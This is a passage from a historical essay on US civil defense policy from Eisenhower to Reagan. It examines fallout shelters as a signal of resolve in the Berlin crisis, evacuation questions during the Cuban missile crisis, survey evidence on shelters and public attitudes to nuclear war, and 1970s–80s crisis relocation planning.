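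The minutes also do not show how much protection would have changed Eisenhower's mind about surviving a war. In January he said that any further shelter studies should examine what the "manageable proportions" of disaster were. The Office of Defense Mobilization, which planned for wartime emergencies, then proposed to work out what combination of air defenses and shelters would let the United States survive as a nation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff found the proposal too vague. James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, admitted that this was the central question, but thought the study would take years and was not feasible. The office agreed not to press for it.

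## Fallout shelters as a signal of resolve in the 1961 Berlin crisis

Three years after Eisenhower refused to build fallout shelters for the whole country, President Kennedy proposed a national program and then promoted it during a confrontation over Berlin. Besides protecting people, shelters might show the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that the United States would fight a nuclear war rather than give up West Berlin.

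### From insurance to a crisis measure

Kennedy announced the program on May 25, 1961, in the message to Congress that presented civil defense as insurance. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *New Civil Defense Program* (1961), he wanted to find fallout protection in existing buildings, add shelters to new ones, and help states and localities pay for their own. His request would more than triple the pending civil defense budget, and he assigned the program to the Defense Department.

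When Kennedy met Khrushchev in Vienna in early June, Khrushchev threatened to sign a separate peace treaty with East Germany within six months, which would end the Western powers' rights in West Berlin (Goldberg 2014, *Crisis at Home*). Kennedy replied in a televised speech on July 25. He called up reservists and asked Congress for $3.454 billion in new defense money, including $207 million for civil defense. American Heritage's *When Bunkers Last in the Backyard Bloom'd* gives the amount for shelter as $93 million, and reports that 50 million people heard Kennedy promise to tell them how to protect their families "without delay".

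According to Real Time 1960s, a day-by-day chronicle of the decade, the government's immediate goal was only to find shelter in existing buildings for a quarter of the population, with five days' rations and two weeks' water.

Kennedy also appealed to households in *How You Can Survive Fallout* (Kennedy, 1961), a letter introducing a special feature in Life magazine that September that explained how to build a shelter at home. He told readers that protecting themselves would also strengthen the nation, and that the ability and the will to survive were essential to the country.

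The next month Kennedy (1961), in *Letter to the Members of the Committee on Civil Defense*, set a goal of fallout protection for every American as rapidly as possible. The federal government would provide space for large groups "under very austere conditions", while homeowners, communities and businesses would add better shelters of their own. This plan is more balanced than American Heritage suggests when it describes the letter as a call for private shelters.

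### What officials intended

Kennedy announced the shelter program before he went to Vienna, so the Berlin crisis can explain only why he became so urgent about it. A civil defense history in the Clements Papers attributes the program itself to the crisis, but the timing better fits the argument that shelters were insurance.

Some officials saw shelters as a show of determination. Steuart Pittman, the assistant secretary of defense for civil defense, said that building them gave Americans an opportunity "to demonstrate their will to face up to thermonuclear war". In August 1961, a panel of experts led by Herman Kahn told Congress about the strategic value of civil defense.

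However, the clearest official reasoning about how to impress Khrushchev concerns soldiers. In a letter of July 9, printed in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Volume VIII, National Security Policy*, Secretary of State Dean Rusk urged a significant increase in the armed forces and did not mention shelters. He thought Soviet leaders would notice that the United States was willing to bear the expense and draft more men, and might conclude that it would accept greater risks too. He also thought a permanent increase would deter them better than calling up reservists, whom they would expect to go home when the crisis ended.

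Kennedy also had a domestic reason to act. Nelson Rockefeller, the Republican governor of New York and a likely opponent in 1964, had spent years campaigning for shelters. The National Park Service describes his plan to make them mandatory in New York and then extend the idea elsewhere. Kennedy addressed his October letter to a committee of governors that Rockefeller chaired. If the Berlin crisis had turned into a war scare, Rockefeller could easily have attacked a president who had done nothing about shelters. This evidence is circumstantial, though politicians seldom put such motives in writing.

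The American Prospect infers from a briefing that the shelters had a more alarming purpose, which was to protect Americans from fallout drifting back after an American first strike. On July 20, five days before the speech, military and intelligence officials briefed Kennedy on a hypothetical nuclear war in late 1963. He asked how long citizens would have to stay in shelters after an attack, and an officer estimated two weeks.

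This inference is weak. Kennedy had proposed the shelters two months before the briefing, and his question makes just as much sense if he was thinking of a Soviet attack. Fallout drifting from the Soviet Union would also have lost most of its radioactivity before it reached the United States. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VIII* reports that Defense Secretary McNamara rejected building a full first-strike capability that fall because he thought it infeasible and likely to intensify the arms race.

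But some of the same people worked on both civil defense and first-strike planning. Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, studied civil defense for Kennedy and had also sketched a small first strike with Henry Rowen of the Defense Department. In WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, Kaysen explains that the existing war plan called for firing nearly everything at the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe and China. He and Rowen wanted to know whether aircraft in Europe and on carriers could destroy the Soviet missiles and bombers while killing far fewer civilians, but they did not recommend such a strike.

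Marcus Raskin, whom Kaysen called the "house critic", objected to the plan. Kaysen conceded that drawing up a plan might be a first step toward using it, but answered that having only a plan for an enormous strike might make such a strike more likely. The same disagreement could arise over shelters. Raskin did oppose them, but the evidence for this comes from later accounts. The JFK Library's *Staff memoranda*, which describes Raskin's memos to Kennedy's national security adviser, lists nuclear testing, Germany and alliances among their subjects.

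### What makes a signal convincing

Khrushchev could not tell whether Kennedy would fight for West Berlin. Even a president who intended to give way would say he would fight, because the threat might deter the Soviets, so Khrushchev could learn little from words alone. He could learn more from an action that a determined president would take but a bluffing one would consider too great a sacrifice.

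Suppose Khrushchev thought Kennedy was equally likely to be determined or bluffing, and was certain that a determined president would launch a shelter campaign. If a bluffing president would also launch one nine times in ten, the campaign should raise Khrushchev's estimate that Kennedy was determined only from 50 to 53 percent. If a bluffer would do so just one time in ten, the estimate should rise to 91 percent.

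One of the two main ways to make a bluff costly is to spend so much that only a president who meant to fight would think it worthwhile. The $207 million for civil defense was less than half of one percent of the year's defense budget, and less than one percent of what the Gaither panel had wanted for fallout shelters, so a bluffing president would have spent it gladly. Rusk's larger army would have been a better signal because the United States would have had to keep paying for it.

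The other way is to make backing down more painful. A president who has told families to prepare for nuclear war over West Berlin will look worse if he abandons the city. This is the best case for the shelter campaign as a signal, and it doesn't depend on whether the shelters would have protected anyone. But Kennedy had already promised in the same speech to defend the city, so it is hard to see how much the shelters added. A frightened public might also have welcomed a compromise, as John Foster Dulles had predicted in 1958.

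Kahn argued that shelters make a threat more believable by limiting the damage from a war, but the shelters had to exist to have that effect. Khrushchev's deadline was the end of 1961, and Kennedy wrote in his letter in Life that the survey of public buildings would continue for another year and a half. The program could have done very little to reduce American deaths in a war that winter.

A cautious president who did not intend to start a war over Berlin would have wanted shelters too. Kennedy had explained the shelters to Congress that way in May, and Khrushchev could have believed him.

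### Millions of pamphlets and few shelters

Kennedy and Pittman had presented shelter building as a test of the public's will, so Soviet observers could also see how the public responded. Interest was enormous. Civil defense officials distributed 22 million copies of *The Family Fallout Shelter*, a pamphlet from the Eisenhower administration. There were 40 shelter manufacturers in July, and two months later there were 120 with government approval and hundreds without it. The federal housing agency offered to insure loans for home shelters.

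Many people were curious about home shelters, but few built one. American Heritage reports that officials in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, had handed out 260,000 copies of the pamphlet, but by November 19 only 19 people there had applied for a permit to build a home shelter. A year after the campaign began, 3,500 people across the country had asked for a shelter loan. Nobody knows how many shelters were built in total, and permit figures probably miss some.

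There were practical reasons for this. Prefabricated shelters cost about $2,000. In Elk Grove Village, Illinois, the crawl spaces under the houses were too low to use and the water table was too high for digging, so after three months of enthusiasm the village had no new shelters. One civil defense official inspected 30 home shelters and found that 27 did not meet the minimum standard. Willard Libby, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, told newspaper readers that he had built his shelter for $30, but a brush fire later destroyed part of it.

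These results were a poor guide to American resolve, though they should have discouraged anyone who used shelter building to measure it. A family could favor defending Berlin and still decide that a basement shelter stocked with water was not worth $2,000. Others thought they would die in the first few minutes of an attack whatever they did.

Congress cooperated at first. The House committee reported in September that the new civil defense appropriations were four times those of fiscal year 1960. In 1962 Kennedy asked for a $460 million "shelter incentive" to help schools, hospitals and other nonprofit organizations build community shelters. Time reported that Albert Thomas, a Texas Democrat with a record of defeating civil defense spending, led one of the two subcommittees examining his civil defense request. Chet Holifield, who wanted much more civil defense spending, led the other.

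By July 1962 the request had stalled. Real Time 1960s' *President Kennedy Pushes Fallout Shelters* records Kennedy complaining that nobody was interested in civil defense "when the skies are clear", but that when the clouds came, everyone asked why more had not been done. Congress never approved the substantial spending the administration wanted. An adversary can learn little about what a country will do later from a measure it supports only while it is frightened. Rusk had seen the same weakness in calling up reservists.

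### The quarrel over shooting neighbors

The campaign also started a moral argument that officials had not expected. In August a hardware dealer in Austin, Texas, told reporters that he had put four rifles in his new shelter to keep his neighbors out, and that he would drive them out with tear gas if they got in first. A civil defense official in Riverside County, California, advised residents to pack pistols in case crowds arrived from Los Angeles.

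In late September the Jesuit L. C. McHugh argued in the magazine *America* that people have a right to use force to defend a lifesaving shelter, as they would to defend their lives, and that sacrificing oneself for a neighbor is heroic but not a duty. His argument has some merit, since letting ten more people into a shelter with air and food for five may kill everyone. It is less persuasive when there is room for another child, or when the family outside could never have afforded a shelter.

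Angus Dun, the Episcopal bishop of Washington, called it "utterly immoral" to turn neighbors away with a gun. The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr accused McHugh of justifying murder, and the evangelist Billy Graham also opposed home shelters. Eisenhower said in October that he would walk out of a shelter if his wife and children were not there. His administration had left each property owner responsible for providing shelter.

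Contractors reported that most customers wanted their shelters kept secret, and one in Milwaukee advertised unmarked trucks. Some customers were ashamed, and others presumably did not want their neighbors to know where to go in an attack. A family that hid its shelter was not demonstrating resolve to anyone, including Moscow.

American Heritage credits the clergy with turning the country against home shelters. The clergy probably helped, but few people had been building shelters before the bishops spoke, and the Berlin crisis was easing by then. Digital Commonwealth's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Carl Kaysen, 1986* (1986) summarizes Kaysen's explanation that the administration's shelter push lost favor when Kennedy saw how much the public had overreacted.

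The policy changed mainly in emphasis. The government had planned from the start to use public buildings, and the 1962 request concentrated on community shelters, which anyone nearby could enter without being turned away by an armed homeowner. This did not settle what to do when a community shelter was full, a problem Waskow had raised.

### What Moscow could have concluded

There is little evidence of how Soviet leaders understood the shelter campaign, and their behavior does not settle the question. On August 13, less than three weeks after Kennedy's speech, East Germany sealed off East Berlin. At the end of the month Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union would resume nuclear tests. But he let his December deadline pass without signing the treaty, and the Western powers kept their access to West Berlin.

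Even if American firmness persuaded Khrushchev to stop there, shelters were a small part of it. Kennedy had also called up reservists and sent a military convoy to Berlin. In the fall Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, announced that American nuclear forces were vastly superior to Soviet ones. That must have worried Khrushchev more than the shelters did, since he knew how few long-range missiles he had.

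The Soviet civil defense program was much larger than the American one. A U.S. intelligence estimate of July 11, 1961, found that about 80 million Soviet citizens had received some civil defense instruction and that the Soviet Union was well ahead of the West in urban shelters. The estimate's published summary discusses how far these measures would reduce casualties, but doesn't treat them as evidence that Soviet leaders were ready for war. Soviet analysts may have been equally calm about the American program, but they had more reason for suspicion because Kennedy had promoted it in a speech about fighting for Berlin.

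### Protecting cities before an attack on Cuba

In October 1962 Kennedy had to decide much more urgently how to protect civilians, because the Soviet Union had put nuclear missiles in Cuba and he was considering an invasion. On the evening of October 23 he asked Pittman what civil defense could do.

Pittman reported that 92 million people lived within range of missiles that could travel 1,100 miles. Buildings with fallout protection had room for about 40 million of them, but the government had not finished stocking the space. According to the transcript in *ExComm Meeting of the NSC on the Missile Crisis*, Kennedy then said that the most likely problem in the next ten days was a decision to invade, after which some of the missiles might be fired. He asked, "Can we, say before we invade, evacuate these cities?"

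Kennedy supposed that 10 or 15 missiles might hit the United States, and that Pittman would have about a week's notice of the invasion. He called all-out war "a different problem". Pittman answered that evacuation might make sense if there was no nuclear response, but that if there was fallout, the only protection was in the cities, and rural areas had little or none. The 1961 program had looked for shelter in large city buildings, so evacuating people to escape the blast would also have taken them away from their fallout protection.

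Noise then obscures about 13 minutes of the recording. John McCone, the director of central intelligence, summarized the discussion in CIA's *Executive Committee Meeting on 23 Oct. 1962 6:00 PM* (1962). Officials told Kennedy that they could move food, obtain space and put up shelter signs without too much publicity. McCone concluded that little could or would be done, and that any such steps would alarm the public.

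The JFK Library's *Record of Action of the Second Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962) shows that Kennedy asked Pittman for a special plan to cover the southeastern states during a possible invasion. Kennedy expected to review it the next day. The White House also ordered a speedup of civil defense. The file on that order, in the JFK Library's *National Security Action Memoranda* (1962), begins on October 24.

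This is much closer to what the critics feared than anything in the minutes of Eisenhower's meetings. Kennedy was thinking about protecting civilians as part of preparing an attack. He also had in mind a war involving only a few missiles, in which protection could do the most good. If Pittman had told him that the cities could be safely evacuated in a week, an invasion might have seemed less dangerous.

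But Kennedy was already considering the invasion when he asked, and nothing in the transcript or in McCone's memo shows him making his decision depend on the answer. Any responsible president would have wanted to know how to protect people from a risk he was about to create. Kennedy did not invade, and poor civil defense may have been one reason, but he also had to consider the risk of a Soviet move against Berlin and a wider nuclear war.

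Evacuating cities across the Southeast for a week would have made the invasion more dangerous, because it would have alerted the missile crews in Cuba to the coming attack and given them time to get ready to fire.

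## Did shelters make the public more willing to accept nuclear war?

The professors who warned in 1961 that shelters would create a false sense of security were guessing about what other people would think. Early in 1963, interviewers for Columbia University's Bureau of Applied Social Research surveyed 1,828 residents of nine communities in the Northeast, from central Harlem to a town beside a bomber base in Massachusetts. The Office of Civil Defense paid for the survey, and Levine and Modell (1964) reported the results in *The American Public and the Fallout-Shelter Issue*.

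Most of the interviews (1,382) were with a cross-section of householders. The researchers also searched building inspectors' files for families who had planned shelters, and interviewed people in 76 homes whose owners said they had one. They also interviewed many of the neighbors and 110 local leaders, such as mayors, police chiefs and clergymen.

The Cuban missile crisis had ended only about three months earlier. According to *Poll Trends*, a review of polling on the crisis, more than 20 percent of Americans remained worried about Cuba through March 1963.

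### Why so many people approved and so few built

About nine in ten people had an opinion about fallout shelters, and six in ten of those were in favor. In the nine communities, 57 percent wanted public shelters built locally, and about three in four did if the federal or state government paid. But only 17 percent had taken any precaution against a nuclear attack, and very few of those had built a shelter. Only three people mentioned a need for shelters when interviewers asked them to name the most important problems facing their community.

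People could approve of shelters without having the money or land to build one. More than half of the respondents said they would definitely or probably build a shelter if they had the space and the money, but most lacked one or both. Poorer and less educated people approved of shelters most and were the least able to build them. Many respondents also seem to have thought that protecting them was the government's job, and Americans generally believed the government was already spending far more on civil defense than it was.

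About one person in five had thought seriously about building a shelter at some point, and more than half of those had since dropped the idea. They cited the expense and the easing of world tensions about equally often.

Solomon (1963), speaking for a committee of the American Psychological Association, told a House subcommittee that June that public opinion was "concertedly anti-shelter". That is hard to reconcile with the Columbia figures. Few people had built shelters, which might suggest opposition, but among those who had never seriously considered building one, only a third gave opposition to the program as their reason.

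The critics were right that many people would trust shelters. Only 35 percent of respondents thought people in their neighborhood would have at least an even chance of surviving an attack, but 71 percent thought so if those people were in fallout shelters. Respondents still worried about whether the shelters were strong enough and what they would find when they came out.

Although the United States had no working missile defense, 71 percent of respondents believed it could successfully defend itself against a nuclear missile attack. Most of them were thinking of deterrence or existing weapons. Hardly any had a shelter, so shelters cannot have been the main source of this overconfidence.

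### Fear of war and support for shelters

People who worried more about nuclear war were more likely to favor shelters. Worry may have led them to want protection, or talk of shelters may have made them worry.

Levine and Modell had some evidence for the first explanation. They asked respondents for their overall opinion of shelters before and after a series of questions about the likelihood and consequences of nuclear war, and opinions were more favorable the second time. Thinking about war had apparently made shelters more attractive. But everyone answered the questions about war, so there was no comparison group to test whether opinions would have improved anyway after some time spent discussing shelters.

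Solomon suggested the second explanation, telling Congress that merely taking part in a shelter program might make people think war was imminent. Even if that is true, expecting a war is different from being willing to accept one. Someone who thinks war is coming may want the government to compromise, as John Foster Dulles feared in 1958, or may want it to strike first.

Approval of shelters was also a poor guide to people's views on using nuclear weapons. In the Columbia survey, women and younger people were more likely to favor shelters. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies and found that these groups were somewhat less willing than others to accept the use of nuclear force. If people had supported shelters mainly because they favored confrontation, these groups should have supported them less. Differences by social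 class are evidence for the opposite view, since poorer and less educated people favored shelters more and, in some of the studies Fiske reviewed, were also more willing to accept nuclear force.

### What shelter builders thought about force

People who had built shelters did think differently about war. Levine and Modell found that builders tended to regard armed force as a legitimate tool of national policy, while other people more often saw it as an evil that should be eliminated from international affairs. Builders did not favor a preventive attack on the Soviet Union, but they did not want the United States to promise never to launch one. They were also less willing than others to move money from weapons to finding cures for disease.

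However, the shelter builders in the Columbia survey were just as willing as other people to limit the use of force if a strong world organization guaranteed the limits. The headline of Science News' *Shelter Owners Pro-War* (April 1963) gave a much simpler picture. It would have been unfair to the Columbia builders, who mostly wanted the United States to keep its options open.

Shelter builders' views on the use of force may have led them to build shelters, rather than the shelters changing their views. Suppose that in a town of 10,000 adults, 40 percent accept the use of force and 60 percent do not. If 2 percent of the first group and 1 percent of the second build shelters, 80 builders will accept force and 60 will not. A survey would then find that 57 percent of builders accept force, compared with about 40 percent of everyone else, even if no shelter had changed anyone's mind.

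Builders were also wealthier, better educated, better informed and more involved in local affairs than their fellow townspeople, and much more likely to own a detached house. Wealth and education probably do not explain their views on force, since some of the studies in Fiske's review found that richer and better educated people were less supportive of using nuclear weapons. Most likely, families who could afford a shelter were more inclined to buy one if they already thought the country might have to fight. But Levine and Modell could not test this, because they interviewed builders only after the decision had been made.

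*Divergent Reactions to the Threat of War* (Ekman 1963) compares shelter groups with peace groups, where the selection problem is even worse. People usually join either kind of group because of what they already think about war. Many in both groups may even have started with the same fear, since Fiske describes research in which people who favored disarmament reported the most worry about nuclear war.

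The condition of the shelters gives some reason to doubt that they made their owners bolder. Only half of the 76 were structurally adequate by official standards. Thirteen had ventilators, eight had radiation detectors, and more shelters contained comforts than drinking water. Most builders were at least somewhat confident in their shelters, but few were very confident. Modest confidence in a shelter seems unlikely to make someone welcome nuclear war, though it might make them slightly more tolerant of a tough policy.

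Levine and Modell also looked for effects on the builders' neighbors, grouping them by how many blocks away they lived. Three-quarters of the builders said their neighbors knew about the shelter, which suggests that the secrecy contractors described was less common than it seemed. Almost all the neighbors were indifferent. Some of the less well-off neighbors agreed that shelters were useful but not that they were desirable, which Levine and Modell attributed to resentment of a purchase they could not afford. This is good evidence against the fear that home shelters would set neighbors against each other. It is weak evidence about whether protection changes views of war, because a neighbor's shelter offered at most a chance of being let in.

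Interviewing the same people before and after they built shelters would have helped show whether shelters changed their views. Researchers could carry out repeat interviews. *Poll Trends* describes a study in which interviewers returned to 547 of 1,126 people in two communities between October 27 and November 4, 1962, as the Cuban crisis was ending. But even repeat interviews with builders could mislead, because the event that persuaded a family to build, such as a Soviet threat to Berlin, might also have hardened its views.

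### Confidence fell, but attitudes changed unevenly

If feeling protected makes the public more willing to accept nuclear war, that willingness should have declined as Americans came to feel less protected. Fiske reports that about 40 percent of Americans in the 1950s rated their chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor, compared with about 70 percent in 1983. In the early 1950s, 68 percent thought the military would protect the country completely or at least prevent heavy damage. By the 1980s most people no longer believed this, and some communities were rejecting federal evacuation plans.

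The typical American in Fiske's review thought that using atomic weapons against Japan had been necessary and proper but no longer accepted their use, a change that fits the critics' theory. Support for arms control fits it less well. About 77 percent of Americans favored a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons in the early 1980s, and Fiske describes that support as having held firm since 1945, including years when people felt much safer.

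These trends are weak evidence either way. The Soviet arsenal grew enormously over the same period, which gave Americans good reason both to expect to die in a nuclear war and to oppose starting one. They might have turned against nuclear weapons just as much if they had still felt protected.

Fiske also found that most people did nothing about nuclear war beyond stating an opinion. They did not join organizations, sign petitions or write to their representatives. So even if shelters had made the public somewhat bolder, it might have put little pressure on a president. Shelters could still have mattered if they made voters less likely to punish a president for taking risks.

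### Experiments on using nuclear weapons

Researchers can avoid the selection problem by randomly assigning people to read different descriptions of a crisis. In 2013 the political scientists Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published an influential experiment of this kind, in which people read about a planned attack on a terrorist group's nuclear weapons laboratory. Support for a nuclear strike rose as the descriptions made it more effective relative to a conventional one. Sagan and Valentino later wrote a scenario in which the United States could drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to end a ground war that would otherwise kill 20,000 American troops.

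*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) presented variations of the Iranian scenario to 2,957 American adults. Respondents chose between continuing the ground war and dropping the bomb. The United States was expected to win either way, but in most versions the bomb would prevent all the expected American troop deaths. Those deaths ranged from 100 to 40,000 across versions, and the bomb would kill either 100,000 or 2 million Iranian civilians. Another version mentioned political tension and public opposition at home instead of troop deaths.

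Support for using the bomb rose with the number of American troops it would save, even among people who opposed nuclear weapons. The prospect of only 100 American deaths produced significant support, more than in the version that mentioned no American deaths. Support was also strongly related to people's existing attitudes. Slovic and colleagues scored respondents on punitive views about matters such as the death penalty, and those with higher scores were more willing to use the bomb. In a survey of shelter owners, such differences could easily be mistaken for an effect of shelters. An experiment reduces this risk because random assignment spreads punitive people roughly evenly among the groups.

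The number of American lives at stake therefore affects what the public will support. But in this scenario Americans die if the United States does not use the bomb, whereas shelters would reduce the number who die in retaliation if it does. The respondents' choice put no American civilians at risk, so the experiment cannot show whether people would support a nuclear strike more readily if they had access to shelters.

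Another of its findings may still apply to shelters. Respondents were more willing to use the bomb when it cut American deaths from 8,000 to zero than when it cut them from 20,000 to 12,000, though it saved 8,000 people in both cases. If opinion about civilian deaths works the same way, shelters that cut the toll from 60 million to 40 million might change few minds, as Nixon argued in 1958, while a shield that was supposed to stop every missile might change many.

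Slovic and colleagues also found that people appalled by a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians might support it as a lesser evil when the alternative was one that would kill 2 million. Herman Kahn's table of possible American losses allowed a similar comparison, since 20 million deaths look less terrible beside 160 million. Civil defense planning might therefore have made war seem more acceptable even if nobody built a shelter. This is speculative, because the hypothetical victims in the experiment were foreigners, while those in Kahn's table would be his readers and their families.

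*People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* (Kause, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) maps 256 articles published from 1987 to January 2024, covering 309 studies with more than 640,000 participants. Some researchers asked people how well they thought shelters would work, but Kause and colleagues describe no experiment that varied how well the respondents themselves were protected. They also caution that short written scenarios only partly resemble a real leader's decision.

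### An experiment that could settle the question

A survey experiment could give everyone the same crisis, such as a blockade of an allied city by a nuclear-armed country, and vary only what they read about shelters:

| Description of protection | American deaths if nuclear war follows |
|---|---|
| No mention of shelters | 100 million |
| A national shelter program that experts say will not work | 100 million |
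| Shelters that will save a third of the victims | 67 million |
| Shelters that will save nine-tenths of the victims | 10 million |

Respondents would then choose whether the United States should give way, negotiate, send troops or threaten to use nuclear weapons. Separate questions would ask how likely they thought war was, whether they expected to survive one and whether they supported arms control. The experiment includes the ineffective program because, as Solomon suggested, simply hearing about shelters might make people expect war. If that program changed opinions as much as the effective ones, the cause would be alarm rather than protection.

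People might also become more willing to stand firm because they expected the other country to back down once Americans had shelters, as Kahn argued it would. To test this, the researchers could tell half of the respondents that standing firm carries a 1 in 10 chance of nuclear war with or without shelters. If effective shelters still made those respondents favor a nuclear threat, they would be accepting the same chance of war more readily because it would kill fewer Americans, as the critics feared.

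If 30 percent of people without shelters supported a nuclear threat, the study would need about 1,400 people per group to reliably detect a rise to 35 percent among people with shelters. Slovic and colleagues had 198 to 245 per group, enough to detect a difference of about 13 percentage points.

The best test would use real shelters, because owning a shelter is different from reading about one. A government could offer free home shelters by lottery, and researchers could interview all the applicants before the draw and for several years afterward. Everyone who applied would have wanted a shelter, so any lasting difference between winners and losers would probably come from the shelters. The researchers would have to compare all the winners, including those who never finished building, with all the losers, because the most worried families might be the most likely to finish.

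The Kennedy administration could have done something similar at little extra cost by choosing at random which towns got their public shelters first. Then, during a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis, interviewers would have had to ask people in both sets of towns about foreign policy, because a shelter may not affect people's views until they think they might need it.

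## Evacuation plans and the local governments that refused them

The federal government never provided effective shelters for whole towns, but in the late 1970s it began assigning most American cities a place to evacuate to. Planners called this crisis relocation. It needed state and local governments to cooperate, so city councils that had never had a say in nuclear strategy could refuse to take part.

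### How the evacuation would work

The plan assumed that days or weeks of tension would precede a war. When the president gave the order, about 150 million people, two-thirds of the population, would leave some 400 "risk areas" for about 2,000 "host areas", mostly small towns at least 50 miles away. *President Reagan's Civil Defense Program* (1982), a newsletter from the Center for Defense Information, a Washington group that opposed the program, describes the risk areas as 63 important military sites and about 330 other places, including urban areas of 50,000 people or more. Most people would drive. Some areas would need at least three days to empty, and large cities at least a week.

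The evacuees would then need protection from fallout. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) expected to find about 1.5 million suitable buildings in the host areas. Crews with bulldozers, shovels and buckets would pile earth around and on top of the buildings. Tens of millions of other people would build their own shelters from instructions printed in newspapers. Three to five people would typically work 6 to 18 hours each, using small trees or doors for the roof. They were to bring tools and at least two weeks of food and water. The newsletter estimated that shelters for 10,000 people could take 300,000 to 500,000 logs, or 30 to 50 per person.

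About four million essential workers would move with their families to nearer host areas and commute back in two shifts to run key industries and police the evacuated cities. FEMA recognized that many would stay with their families rather than commute unless they had good blast shelters at work, which nobody had built.

President Reagan's directive of February 1982, the White House's *US Civil Defense Policy* (1982), set a goal of saving about 80 percent of Americans this way. It assumed that the country would have warning and that the Soviet Union would aim mainly at military and industrial targets. A government study from 1978 had estimated how many Americans would survive the immediate effects of a major nuclear exchange in the mid-1980s:

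| Where city people are | If the attack is not aimed at people | If it is |
|---|---|---|
| At home | 35–65% | 25–40% |
| In host areas | 60–90% | 50–70% |

The 80 percent goal is in the upper half of the most favorable range. But even if the Soviet Union had aimed at the evacuees, more people would have survived in the countryside than in the cities. The estimates leave out later deaths from hunger, disease and cold, which might have been especially common among families living in trenches.

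### From Schlesinger to PD-41

Evacuation planning came back in 1972 largely because it was cheap. The government had stopped marking and stocking shelters and intended to resume when a crisis came. In 1975 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger ordered relocation plans. According to Blanchard, he wanted the United States to be able to respond in kind if the Soviet Union tried to intimidate it by evacuating Soviet cities, and to save lives if an attack seemed imminent.

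At first, the evacuation plans had little preparation behind them. *Talking Points for Secretary of Defense for NSC Meeting* (1976) concedes that with a week's warning the existing program would add only a few million survivors, and that adding many more would require a year's warning, which was unrealistic.

President Carter ordered a review, which the political scientist Samuel Huntington ran from the National Security Council staff. In *PRC Meeting on Civil Defense*, a 1978 memo to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Huntington recommended spending $1,625 million over five years instead of $700 million. This would cut the preparation time from a year to one or two weeks. Using the midpoints of the estimates, he calculated that it would also save about 55 million more people, at an extra cost of roughly $17 each. That low price depended on an evacuation no one had tried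 on this scale. The ranges of the estimates for the two budgets also overlapped slightly, so the extra money might have made very little difference.

The memo's attached summary includes a warning that does not appear in the minutes of Eisenhower's shelter meetings twenty years earlier. One group of analysts argued that civil defense could encourage policymakers to take greater risks by giving them the illusion that they could limit the destruction of a nuclear war. They thought exaggerated claims for the program might do more harm than the program itself. Another group thought civil defense had never influenced a crisis decision and never would. A third thought that leaving people unprotected could make leaders too hesitant to act, which implies that protecting them would make leaders more willing to act.

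Carter's advisers had much the same argument on August 3, 1978, according to the minutes of their meeting (Policy Review Committee, 1978). Like Wigner, Brzezinski worried about an orderly Soviet evacuation, and he thought a chaotic American flight in response would badly weaken the president's bargaining position. Spurgeon Keeny, deputy director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said evacuation would make no difference in a crisis and feared the program would raise false expectations. Defense Secretary Harold Brown did not worry that Soviet civil defense would work, but he thought the option to evacuate was worth $100 million.

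That September, Carter signed Presidential Directive 41 (PD-41), which called for plans to relocate people during a crisis. Under the directive, civil defense was meant to enhance deterrence and reduce the chance that the Soviet Union could coerce the United States. Blanchard notes that this was a significant change from Kennedy's argument that civil defense was only insurance. But PD-41 set no deadline, and the next civil defense appropriation was the lowest ever, adjusted for inflation.

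Reagan's directive kept most of Carter's objectives and added a deadline of 1989. FEMA estimated the cost at $4.2 billion over seven years. The Center for Defense Information thought the total could exceed $10 billion, because FEMA had left out major items, including blast shelters for workers.

The directive described civil defense as "an essential ingredient of our nuclear deterrent forces" and made it a goal for Americans to survive even a long nuclear war. The Center for Defense Information concluded that the government was preparing to fight and win such a war. The directive did not mention winning, and it relied mainly on offensive weapons for deterrence. But a separate defense document of the period said American nuclear forces must "prevail" in a prolonged war, so the critics had some reason to link civil defense with plans to win. Still, a government could want its people to survive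 a long war without being any more willing to start one.

### How an evacuation would look from Moscow

Supporters of civil defense had recognized the main danger of evacuation years earlier. In 1966 Herman Kahn, Edward Teller, Eugene Wigner and others wrote to President Johnson to object to the government's growing reliance on preparations it would make only when a threat appeared. They warned that such measures might be too provocative or too alarming to order in a fast-moving crisis. Permanent shelters mostly avoid this problem because a government can build them in peacetime, whereas crisis relocation saved money by leaving almost everything until the crisis.

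If Soviet leaders already feared an American attack and then saw American cities emptying, they might conclude that their threat to retaliate was weakening every day and that they should act before the evacuation was complete. By the midpoints of Huntington's estimates, the share of Americans who would survive Soviet retaliation would rise from about half to three-quarters in a week or two. The Heritage Foundation's *The New Case for Civil Defense*, which favored civil defense, attributes this fear to supporters of mutual vulnerability, who expected each side to be anxious to fire before the other finished its preparations. In 1962, President Kennedy had considered using evacuation to prepare for an attack when he asked about emptying American cities before invading Cuba.

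Evacuees would have been in danger if an attack came while they were on the roads. Stansfield Turner, the director of central intelligence, told the 1978 meeting that an American strike in the first 6 to 36 hours of a Soviet evacuation might kill slightly more people than if no one had evacuated. The study estimated that a strike at the halfway point would kill 30 million more people than one after the evacuation was complete.

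But killing more civilians would not protect the attacker from retaliation. An attacker that evacuated first would also lose the advantage of surprise, since American forces, according to Brown, could reach a high state of alert in 48 hours. So an evacuation makes more sense as a precaution than as the start of a surprise attack. A frightened government might not reason this way, though, and an evacuation would look much the same if the other side had decided to attack and no longer cared about surprise.

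American planners replied that they would evacuate in response to a Soviet evacuation. Brzezinski thought that if both countries could protect their people equally well, neither would gain by evacuating, so neither would be likely to need to. This is a reasonable argument for having a plan, but it doesn't cover Schlesinger's second reason for evacuating, which was that an attack seemed imminent. In that case, the United States might have evacuated first.

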